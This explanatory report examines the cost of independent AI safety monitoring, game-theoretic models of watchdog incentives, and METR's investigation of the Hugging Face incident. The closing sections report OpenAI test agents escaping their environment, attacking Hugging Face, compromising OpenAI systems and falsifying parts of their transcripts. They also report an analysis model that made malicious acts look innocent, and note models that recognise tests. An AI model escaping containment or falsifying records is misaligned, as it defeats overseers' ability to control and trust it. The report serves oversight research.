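# The Cost of Independently Monitoring AI Developers' Safety Practices, and Who Pays

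## What independent monitoring involves and why it is expensive

Independent monitoring of AI developers means ongoing checks on a company's safety practices by people the company does not employ. It mainly concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta whose AI models are among the most capable or close to it. These companies test their own models before release and publish some of the results, usually in a document called a system card. Outsiders have reason to want a second opinion because the company, though it knows its product best, is also racing to sell it. Other industries accepted outside checks on drugs, aircraft and company accounts, often only after a disaster. In AI, such checks were still largely voluntary at the start of 2026.

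### Scoring, testing and investigating

The cheapest form of checking is to score companies from their public documents. A watchdog (a person or organisation that scrutinises companies on the public's behalf, without a contract to do so) can do this without the company's permission, and the main expense is the time spent reading. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index work mainly in this way. But as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

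Testing or auditing with private access goes further. A third-party evaluator tests a company's models, usually with access that the company grants, and an auditor uses non-public information to check the company's claims and practices against a standard. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, the nonprofit evaluator METR spent a month assessing the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Until recently, most outside testing covered only the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another evaluator, lists what such testing misses: harm that a model does inside the company before release, weak controls around the model, and models that recognise when they are being tested. Each gap is a reason to examine more of the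 company, which costs more.

An audit costs more when the auditor takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company supplies to audits that can rule out serious deception by the company. They put a first-level audit at $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit at $1 million or more, and the top two levels at several million dollars a year. They acknowledge that these are loose guesses, and they consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that carry out assessments of this kind.

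An investigation is a one-off inquiry into a particular incident or allegation. METR carried out a brief one after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators cannot choose the timing, and much of the evidence is on the company's computers. But they can find problems that pre-release tests would miss. According to Apollo Research, the Hugging Face incident happened much too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

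### Where the money goes

Qualified auditors are the hardest resource to obtain. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Developers want to hire the same people, at salaries that a public agency or a small nonprofit struggles to match. Many of these people also own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company they audit, but former employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares quickly, so a strict rule would shrink an already small pool. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*,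 also warn that evaluators and company staff move in the same circles and tend to share ideas about which risks matter.

Computing is another cost, since every question put to a model uses computing time and a test of an AI agent may involve very long runs. Developers often help with API credits, which are prepaid use of their models. These save the evaluator money, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts them as only partial control because a provider can withdraw them. The paper studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests without controlling the computing, data, funding and model access never got beyond partial independence. That result follows in part from how the paper defines independence. Still, another of its cases illustrates the problem. In a 2025 international exercise led by Singapore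 and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record shows no Kenyan team running the models.

Evaluators have to negotiate access, and the developer has most of the bargaining power. They typically get "black-box" access, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings, is rare. Most contracts are confidential and written from scratch, so the parties negotiate scope, timing and the right to publish each time. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes some standard terms, under which evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and take no payment that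 depends on what they find. Negotiation can continue even after a developer publicly promises access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12, 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of assessors but judged that the access fell short of the pledge.

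Giving evaluators deeper access means more secrets have to be protected. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and design. A leak could help competitors, or criminals looking for ways around the safeguards. The usual precautions, which other industries also use, are monitored laptops, document rooms on company premises, temporary accounts and background checks. Engineers are also working on secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer chip in which a test can run without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Evaluators also need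 to protect their test questions, which become useless if a developer trains its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to rule this out.

Researchers face legal risk with or without a contract. An outsider probing a model for weaknesses may have to break the company's terms of use, and risks losing the account or being sued. A contracted auditor may be sued by a company whose share price drops after a critical report. Auditors have far less capital than the developers they examine, so they may sensibly refuse the riskiest systems, which most need examination. One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrow one because they fear a broad one would leave nobody liable when something goes wrong.

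Assessments have to be repeated because a developer can change a model, its instructions or the software around it at any time, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or serious incident, and using automated monitoring for the fastest changes. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a proposal before the Massachusetts legislature that would require outside evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. At the price of a first-level audit, three rounds a year would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million per developer.

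Tests also have to be replaced as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a question tells models apart only if its difficulty is close to what the best models can do. Once every model can answer it, someone has to write a harder one. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because fewer experts can write it. If so, each new generation of tests costs more than the last, even if the evaluators do nothing more ambitious than before.

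Some of the money goes to waste. Evaluators report query limits that severely slow their work and software faults that appear only after hours of testing. A developer may add a new setting without warning or update the model halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results. When its servers are busy, it may substitute a weaker or compressed version without saying so, and the evaluator has few ways of noticing. Evaluators seldom have time to start over. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

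Monitoring also costs the company money, even when it doesn't pay the evaluators. Its staff must set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the visitors, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that standard terms and a dedicated liaison officer would reduce this burden. But Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." If he is right, some of the burden would remain, because those people are engineers with other work to do. A developer that gives evaluators access therefore has expenses that a more secretive rival avoids.

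### Why nobody wants to pay

Monitoring is scarce partly because a published finding is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. High cost alone would not make monitoring scarce, since companies and governments pay for many expensive things.

Suppose an investigation costs $1 million, and twenty parties (insurers, large customers, government departments, rival developers) each value the result at $200,000. Together they would gain $4 million in value, $3 million more than the cost, but any one party that paid the whole bill would lose $800,000. If they split the bill evenly, each would pay $50,000 and come out $150,000 ahead. A party that expects the other nineteen to cover the cost does even better by paying nothing, because it can still read the published result and get the full $200,000 in value. Leaving others to pay for a public good in this way is called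 free-riding, and if all twenty parties do it, the investigation doesn't happen.

Esposito and Zhang give a general version of the argument for AI tests. Let V be the value of a valid test to society and C the cost of producing it. Society would choose the investment that maximizes V − C. A private producer who captures only a fraction α of the value maximizes αV − C instead, and so stops investing sooner. In the example above, α is one twentieth, so the single payer compares a benefit of $200,000 with a bill of $1 million. The size of the shortfall in investment depends on α, which will differ from one kind of monitoring to another.

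Monitoring can be funded without a collective agreement in two ways, but both have drawbacks. The payer can keep the findings private and sell them, in which case the public learns little. Alternatively, a single party may value the result at more than $1 million and pay for it alone. The most likely candidate is the developer, because a favorable report can win over customers and insurers, but this also gives the developer an interest in what the report concludes.

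### A field of a few hundred people

The field is about as small as this reasoning suggests, although a shortage of experts would also explain its size. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, with £66 million a year in public money, had more than 100 technical staff. All of them had a fraction of the developers' computing power, staff and specialised tools.

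METR was looking for donors when its *November 2025 progress report* estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. News came in October 2026 that six METR staff would work with employee-style access, which was a welcome step but involved very few people. Irwin reported the following month that there were still far too few qualified people for a regime as strict as the Massachusetts proposal. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

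### Who might pay

According to Adan and colleagues, an independent evaluator can choose its methods and publish its findings without undue pressure from the developer or whoever supplies its resources. It also needs the means to repeat its tests and continue its work. Every possible payer puts at least one of these conditions in doubt.

- Volunteers give their own time and answer to no funder, but can they see past the public documents, or carry on for years?
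- Nonprofits that criticise a company may have to pay lawyers as well as researchers, so will the threat of legal action make them more timid?
- Employees who report a problem from inside stake their careers on it, and how far can the public rely on someone with a grievance, or with shares in the company?
- Philanthropists can pay for work that nobody else will buy, but do evaluators then take on their donors' view of the risks, as critics suggest when, in Curi's account in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), they attack some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement?
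- If the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, will an auditor who hopes for another contract deliver bad news?
- Taxpayers can fund a government institute, but will ministers who want a thriving AI industry let it publish embarrassing results?
- An industry pool, filled by voluntary contributions or by a levy (a compulsory charge on developers), separates the auditor's fee from any one company, yet who sets the amount and chooses the auditors?
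- Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, which is a good reason to want the truth, but would they pay to examine harms that no policy covers?
- Business customers could insist on an audit and bear its cost in the price they pay, but would they ask about dangers to anyone besides themselves?

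## Game models of when costly checking survives

Free-riding leaves too little money for checks whose results everyone can read. A watchdog that keeps its whole reward has a different problem, because the reward usually depends on finding something wrong. If the threat of an investigation makes developers behave, the watchdog earns nothing. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s using a model called the inspection game, first for arms control and later for tax collection and financial auditing.

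### The inspection game

A developer can follow its safety procedures or cut corners. Cutting corners gains it g, perhaps through an earlier release. A watchdog chooses whether to pay c to investigate. An investigation always reveals whether the developer cut corners. If it did, the developer loses f in fines and departing customers, and the watchdog earns r in donations, subscriptions or prize money. Investigating a careful developer earns the watchdog nothing. Neither side knows the other's choice in advance.

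If f is larger than g and r is larger than c, the only equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone) mixes some investigating with some corner-cutting. If watchdogs always investigated, developers would always comply, and the watchdogs would be spending c for nothing. Once they stopped, developers would cut corners and investigating would be worthwhile again.

Let p be the chance of an investigation and q the share of developers that cut corners. A developer that cuts corners gets g − pf on average, while one that complies gets zero, so developers are indifferent between the two when p = g/f. A watchdog that investigates gets qr − c on average, while one that doesn't investigate gets zero, so watchdogs are indifferent when q = c/r.

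Suppose an investigation costs $400,000, within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for a first-level audit, and earns $2 million if it succeeds. Then q, the share of developers who cut corners, is 0.4/2, or 20%. If the cost doubles to $800,000, the share doubles to 40%. If the cost rises above $2 million, an investigation loses money even when every developer cuts corners, so nobody investigates and all of them do.

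The share of developers who cut corners, q, does not depend on the penalty f. If cutting corners gains a developer $5 million and getting caught costs it $50 million, watchdogs investigate 10% of the time. Doubling the penalty halves that to 5%, but 20% of developers still cut corners, because watchdogs investigate less when behaviour improves. In this game, only cheaper investigations or larger rewards for watchdogs reduce corner-cutting in the long run.

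In equilibrium, the watchdog also only breaks even on its investigations. Each one costs $400,000, and one in five earns $2 million, an average of $400,000 per investigation. The watchdog therefore needs funding that doesn't depend on what it catches to pay for rent, training, legal insurance and anything else not included in c.

### Strategies that spread by copying

The inspection game assumes that players work out the equilibrium. Evolutionary game theory, which came from biology, assumes only that they copy strategies that do well. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common, and occasionally a player tries another at random. If x is the share of watchdogs that investigate, then in the usual equation x grows at the rate x(1 − x)(qr − c). With the first set of numbers, investigating becomes more common when more than 20% of developers cut corners and less common when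 fewer do. Developers react in turn, so the shares of watchdogs that investigate and developers that cut corners tend to circle the equilibrium without settling on it.

Researchers have applied this method to AI oversight in a series of papers since 2023. The Anh Han of Teesside University is an author of all four models described below, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The authors chose the payoffs, which are in arbitrary units, so the models can show which way a change pushes behaviour but cannot predict how many real companies would respond.

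### Paying auditors for catches

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) ask how a government should pay private auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad. In their model, fifty AI companies race to bring out a new capability, and each must use one of fifty auditors. A diligent auditor buys good tools and hires good staff. In the main example, it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but makes a loss of 1 before any government payment. A lax auditor catches nobody and breaks even.

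Companies see how hard the auditor works before they decide how careful to be. They may always work safely, always cut corners, or work safely only under a diligent auditor. Cutting corners makes a company faster but risks a disaster that destroys its winnings. If the auditor catches a company cutting corners, that company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. The paper focuses on the "dilemma zone", the range of risks and speed advantages in which companies would do better overall if they all worked safely, but competition pushes them to cut corners.

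A flat payment to every auditor changes nothing, because a lax auditor still earns 1 more than a careful one. The paper therefore compares two conditional payments. Under "adversarial incentives", the government pays an auditor only when it catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays every auditor and takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's earnings for a payment of 1.2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

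| What companies do | Paid per catch: diligent | Paid per catch: lax | Vigilant: diligent | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always cut corners | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only under a diligent auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the government pays per catch, the lax auditor earns more than the diligent one whatever companies do. Bova and colleagues report that spending more on bounties does not help. A bounty of 2 would put the diligent auditor ahead, with earnings of 0.2, if companies always cut corners. But companies can see the diligence and start to behave safely, which leaves nobody to catch, and the diligent auditor again loses 1. In the simulations, auditors learn to skip the investment and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe.

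Vigilant incentives make diligent auditors more profitable than lax ones in one case, when companies work safely only because the auditor is diligent. The payment must also exceed the profit gap between the two kinds of auditor, which is 1 here. If lax auditors catch unsafe companies at a rate d, the payment must exceed the gap divided by 1 − d², so a rate of one half raises the threshold from 1 to about 1.33. In the simulations, these incentives make diligent auditing much more common and reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone.

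Even so, some auditors remain lax. If companies come to work safely out of habit, a lax auditor earns 1.2 and a diligent one 0.2, so auditors grow complacent and companies can go back to cutting corners. Paying 20% of the money as bounties also eliminated the scheme's benefits, though paying 10% did limited damage. The paper warns that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it rates auditors by how many violations they expose. A donor who funds only watchdogs that have recently exposed a scandal would have much the same effect.

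The formulas generously assume that the government eventually discovers every violation an auditor missed. Suppose it discovers only a share m. A lax auditor then keeps its payment whenever a miss goes undiscovered, and a diligent auditor does better only if the payment exceeds 1/m. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the misses. If it discovered half, it would have to pay more than 2. The paper acknowledges that governments would need to monitor AI companies themselves, which means taxpayers would pay for two layers of checking, but it leaves out the cost of the government's own monitoring.

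### Journalists, commentators and their readers

Many watchdogs have no government contract and depend on an audience. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models four populations: commentators, AI users, developers and regulators. Commentators, such as journalists and other opinion leaders, either pay to investigate and are always right, or guess and are sometimes wrong. Users either follow the commentators' recommendations or never adopt the technology. Developers choose whether to pay for safety, and regulators choose whether to pay for effective enforcement.

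A commentator gains reputation b for a correct recommendation and loses l for a wrong one. Let y be the share of users who follow recommendations, w the chance that a guess is wrong, and c the cost of investigating. Investigating is worthwhile when yw(b + l) is greater than c, because each mistake avoided saves l and earns b, but only to the extent that users follow recommendations. Suppose b and l are both 1, guesses are wrong half the time, and investigating costs 0.5. If every user follows recommendations, yw(b + l) equals 1, so investigating is worthwhile. If only four users in ten do, it falls to 0.4 and guessing is the better choice.

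When the model assumed that commentators always investigated developers diligently, users came to trust their recommendations and developers built safe products, even without effective regulators. When commentators could choose whether to investigate, the outcome depended on how much their accuracy affected their reputations. If it had little effect, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

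Good reporting also led regulators to stop paying for enforcement, because they had little left to catch. In a second version of the model, commentators investigated the regulators instead, and effective enforcement became more important to the outcome. Journalism about developers may therefore replace the public oversight that its supporters hope it will supplement, and move the cost from taxpayers to readers.

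Two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, also played all four roles in the paper's game. When the reputational reward was high enough, the models playing commentators investigated. This is weak support, since the models were given every payoff in the prompt and told to maximise their own.

A commentator in this model earns as much for a correct all-clear as for a correct warning, so good behaviour by developers should not reduce its income, provided the guesser's error rate is fixed at one half. But a commentator who called every developer safe without investigating would be wrong only as often as developers are unsafe, which is rarely once deterrence works. With b and l at 1, a cost of 0.5 and every user listening, investigating would be more profitable than this only while more than 25% of developers were unsafe. The threshold is c/(b + l), which has the same form as the inspection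 game's c/r but a different reward.

### How lazy watchdogs displace diligent ones

Suppose two watchdogs each receive $500,000 a year from funders who see only their published reports. One spends $400,000 on investigations, leaving $100,000 for salaries, publicity and fundraising. The other spends $50,000 rewriting company documents, leaving $450,000. If the reports look equally convincing, the second watchdog grows faster and newcomers copy it, while the first must cut its investigations or close. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and the funders may not learn the difference until a serious failure, which could be years away.

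The displacement depends on the two kinds of watchdog being hard to tell apart. In Bova's model, the government cannot identify lax auditors in advance, and in Balabanova's, a user follows commentators in general and cannot pick out the careful ones. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users can tell good outlets from bad ones. They can pay for a good outlet, which judges developers correctly 90% of the time in the main example, or follow a bad outlet that is free but no more accurate than a coin toss. They can also adopt everything or nothing.

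In the paper's worked example, the bad outlet soon loses its followers because its reports are no better than a coin toss. Following a coin toss always earns half of what adopting everything would earn, so one of the two unconditional strategies, adopting everything or adopting nothing, is at least as good. The good outlet then loses readers too. Its reports make unsafe products unprofitable, so developers switch to safe ones, and users find that they can skip the subscription and adopt everything. Unsafe developers return to exploit these users, the good outlet becomes valuable again, and the cycle repeats.

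In that example, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for the good outlet. By a rough calculation, the subscription is worth more than blind trust only when at least 12% of developers are unsafe. If the price doubles to 0.1, the threshold rises to 18%. As in the inspection game, the more expensive the check, the more wrongdoing there must be before anybody will pay for it.

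Some populations never reach the cycle. When half the developers started out safe, the cycle went on indefinitely, but when 45% did, users stopped adopting AI and every developer became unsafe. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% ended in this collapse. The collapse looks less final in their simulations of small populations with random experimentation, which regularly recovered even when they started with no safe developers and no willing users.

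In the model, the good outlet is always available, even after it has lost all its readers, so it can resume work as soon as demand returns. A real investigative team would probably disperse after two years without income, and its former members might be working for the developers. To keep the team together, somebody would have to pay it through the quiet periods, when its work appears least necessary.

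Users can also check for themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated dealings between a user and a developer, and treats trust as checking less often. A cautious user might check until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, then check one time in ten. Over 100 rounds, this comes to about 13 checks instead of 100. In the long run, AI in the model was either safe and widely used, unsafe and avoided, or unsafe and adopted anyway. The safe outcome required penalties larger than the extra cost of safety, and checks cheap enough for users to keep making some.

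This suggests a partial answer to the problem of successful deterrence. If checks take little effort and users never stop them completely, a developer cannot count on users' inattention. But a user can verify a chatbot's answer far more easily than a company's security or its internal use of an unreleased model. For those, the user would need an audit by someone else, which brings back the cost of checking.

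### How far the assumptions hold

In the inspection game, every exposed violation earns a fixed $2 million. Real rewards depend on who else is investigating and how tired the audience is of exposés. If two watchdogs investigate the same developer and split the reward, each expects $1 million from a violation, and investigating pays only when at least 40% of developers are cutting corners. A third exposé of the same practice may attract no donations at all. A disaster can suddenly raise rewards, but only after the harm has occurred.

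The reward also depends on whom the violation hurts. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to the person using the product, and acknowledge that including wider social harm would need a substantially different model. Readers may pay to learn that a health chatbot gives bad advice, but they have less reason to pay for an investigation into dangers that fall mostly on strangers, such as many of the risks that frontier evaluators study.

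**Large populations.** Bova's main results use 50 companies. With only ten, company behaviour became more erratic and vigilant incentives worked less well. Reducing the number of auditors to ten made no difference, though Bova cautions that this might change if auditors competed directly with one another. By most counts there are fewer than ten frontier developers, so a figure such as "20% cut corners" is best read as the chance that a given developer cuts corners on a given occasion. It is also doubtful that a few rich companies with strategists and lawyers would simply copy one another, since they can look ahead, negotiate with an auditor or coordinate among themselves. None of the four models includes collusion.

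**Correct findings.** If an investigation detects only half of all violations, a watchdog has to investigate two offenders on average to earn one reward, so the share of developers cutting corners rises from 20% to 40%, as it did when the cost of an investigation doubled. False accusations weaken deterrence because they punish developers that complied. Let d be the chance of catching a violator and a the chance of wrongly accusing a careful developer. Developers are indifferent between complying and cutting corners when the frequency of investigation is p = g/((d − a)f). With the earlier gain g of $5 million and penalty f of $50 million, a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% raise the required frequency from 10% to 20%.

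Bova and colleagues note that paying auditors a bounty for each violation they find may lead them to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when companies are behaving well and honest work earns nothing. Commentators in Balabanova's model cannot profit from false alarms, because a wrong recommendation always damages their reputation. In practice, though, the public may never learn whether a commentator was right, particularly if the evidence is confidential.

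Developers in these models never retaliate by suing, withdrawing access or lobbying for a friendlier auditor, but retaliation is easy to add to the inspection game. If exposing a violation brings the watchdog $2 million but also $1.2 million in legal bills, its net reward falls to $800,000, and the share of developers cutting corners rises from 20% to 50%. If the legal bills exceed $1.6 million, nobody investigates. A developer can therefore reduce scrutiny by making findings expensive to publish, even if it hides nothing.

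Governments have interests too. In Balabanova and colleagues' model, regulators benefit whenever users adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales, which gives them some reason to favour a growing industry. Bova and colleagues discuss regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, but do not model it. In their model, the government always takes back the payment from an auditor that missed a violation, even though doing so would publicise a failure in its own oversight. If auditors expected ministers to let them keep the payment, vigilant incentives would work like a flat payment, which changes nothing.

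## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted for days. OpenAI let outsiders examine the evidence while its own inquiry was still under way. They published a dated account of their work, an estimate of their computing bill and the main terms of the arrangement. Readers can use these to work out roughly what an outside investigation costs and who pays for it.

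The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked as a contractor for METR. Both organisations depend largely on donors. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report was 91 pages long, and the post-mortem OpenAI published the same day was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

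### What it cost

The team reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days at the company's offices. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

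METR charged no fee. Its standard policy is to refuse payment for independent assessments but accept free API credits, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Three investigators spent six days on site, so they used about $22,000 in credits per person per day.

The figure is so high because there was too much evidence for people to read unaided. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A transcript of two million tokens holds roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, one person would need about 70 years of full-time work to read them. The team therefore had AI models do most of the reading. At the team's request, OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the models could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million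 on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

| Item | Known amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | None | Nobody |
| Computing | About $400,000 in API credits | OpenAI |
| Investigators' time on site | 18 person-days, salaries unpublished | The nonprofits |
| Writing and revision | Spread over four weeks, hours unpublished | The nonprofits |
| Interviews and data collection | Nine researchers interviewed, hours unpublished | OpenAI |

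The missing salaries probably total less than the computing credits. If all three investigators worked full time for the four weeks between the agreement and publication, at $1,500 a day each including overheads, their 60 working days would cost $90,000. Doubling the daily rate would bring the total to $180,000, still less than half the value of the credits.

The credits alone fall within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues guessed a first-level audit of a company would cost, though this investigation covered only one incident. METR had said it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. That sum would cover the computing for twelve investigations like this one and leave nothing for staff. Running the model presumably cost OpenAI less than it charges customers, so giving credits costs a developer less than buying them would cost an evaluator. Both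 sides therefore have a reason to prefer this arrangement, and a nonprofit would have to raise much more money to do without it.

### Guarding the access

An evaluator with access to frontier models also has to protect that access. In a post on August 31, METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, the codes that give a program access to a model. The key worked only for public models. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits, 50% more than the Hugging Face investigation cost.

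The developer had given METR these credits, so METR lost no money, which is partly why nobody noticed the theft. No budget ran out, and the key had no spending limit. METR's staff were also accustomed to very heavy usage and spurious error messages from their own tests. The thieves had found the key on a server that a researcher had set up personally, with a faulty login check.

In May, attackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps frontier models, began probing METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no private data. Around the same time, an independent security researcher reported a flaw that could have exposed METR's unpublished results, including some sensitive output from private models. METR paid the researcher a bounty and shut down nearly all its public-facing services while it investigated. It has since hired a head of security and bought more help from its security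 contractor, Calif, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

METR doesn't say how much these measures cost in total. It must pay for them whether or not a developer invites it to investigate, and the costs are likely to grow as developers grant deeper access. The developer could absorb the cost of the stolen credits, but METR has to find the money for guards.

### What OpenAI controlled

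OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence it supplied dated from July 7 or later. This period excluded related misbehaviour during training, which OpenAI traced back to May, and the agents' continuing compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day, and the transcripts supported this. The team had no mandate to check OpenAI's reason for the start date.

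The agreement listed seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had publicly proposed the day before: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This is a reasonable question, though the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the people who designed the test.

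METR's earlier proposal had included three topics that the agreement left out:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour and how OpenAI could correct it

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. The investigation therefore covered the agents' actions but little of the company's conduct. An assessment of how careful OpenAI is would have started with the excluded questions.

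OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important that the text did not describe, and they reported that it had not. The removals they described included some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, so readers cannot check their interpretation of those passages against the original wording. They dropped at least one passage because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

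The team sent OpenAI six versions of the report in three weeks, and OpenAI responded four times. The resulting changes included corrections and edits to structure, emphasis and tone. The team did not see OpenAI's post-mortem before publication, although OpenAI drew on the team's findings to write it.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after a future incident. They say this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

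Refusing a fee does not remove this pressure, because it does not depend on money. Suppose a blunt passage would reduce the chance of another invitation from 80% to 70%, and the next investigation would be as valuable to the public as this one. Publishing the passage would then lose the public, on average, a tenth of the value of an investigation. An investigator who cared only about the public would soften any passage worth less than that. The developer would not have to threaten anyone, and readers could not tell which passages the investigator had softened.

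### Finding out what was missing

On the team's first visit, OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts of its own choosing and part of the message collection. The team asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. The full message collection arrived late on the last day. The team warned in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the evidence was.

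On its second visit, the team tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Complete transcripts would include the agent behind every message. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

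The team had already asked for a broader dataset on August 3, but OpenAI had proceeded with the existing data on the grounds that assembling the rest would take much longer. After the test, OpenAI collected about 1,200 transcripts using a simple search that the team could inspect. On the third visit, the team traced 93 out of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to a likely author. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

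The additional evidence changed the report. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, and it could only then work out how the agents' larger joint projects had developed. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public account would have been much less detailed and based on a minority of the relevant activity. The random test was a cheap way to discover that evidence was missing, and other investigators could use it whenever a company selects the evidence. But obtaining the missing evidence depended on OpenAI's willingness to invite the team back.

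The authors acknowledge in several places in the report that they could not confirm a detail because they had left the premises and no longer had access to the data when they wrote that part.

### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI's models

The investigators did most of their reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI. They set up agents that managed other agents, had them search the transcripts for patterns, and then read a small number of passages themselves. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators tried to check but largely had to accept on trust.

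Wijk and colleagues found many errors in the agents' work, some of which had gone unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect they missed other errors. They judged that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

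The team also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had done something plainly malicious but described it innocently, and Sol's summary did not make this clear. The team had a second copy of Sol review the case, and its review suggested that the first copy might have been too harsh. Such errors do not cancel out over a thousand transcripts, because they all make the agents look better.

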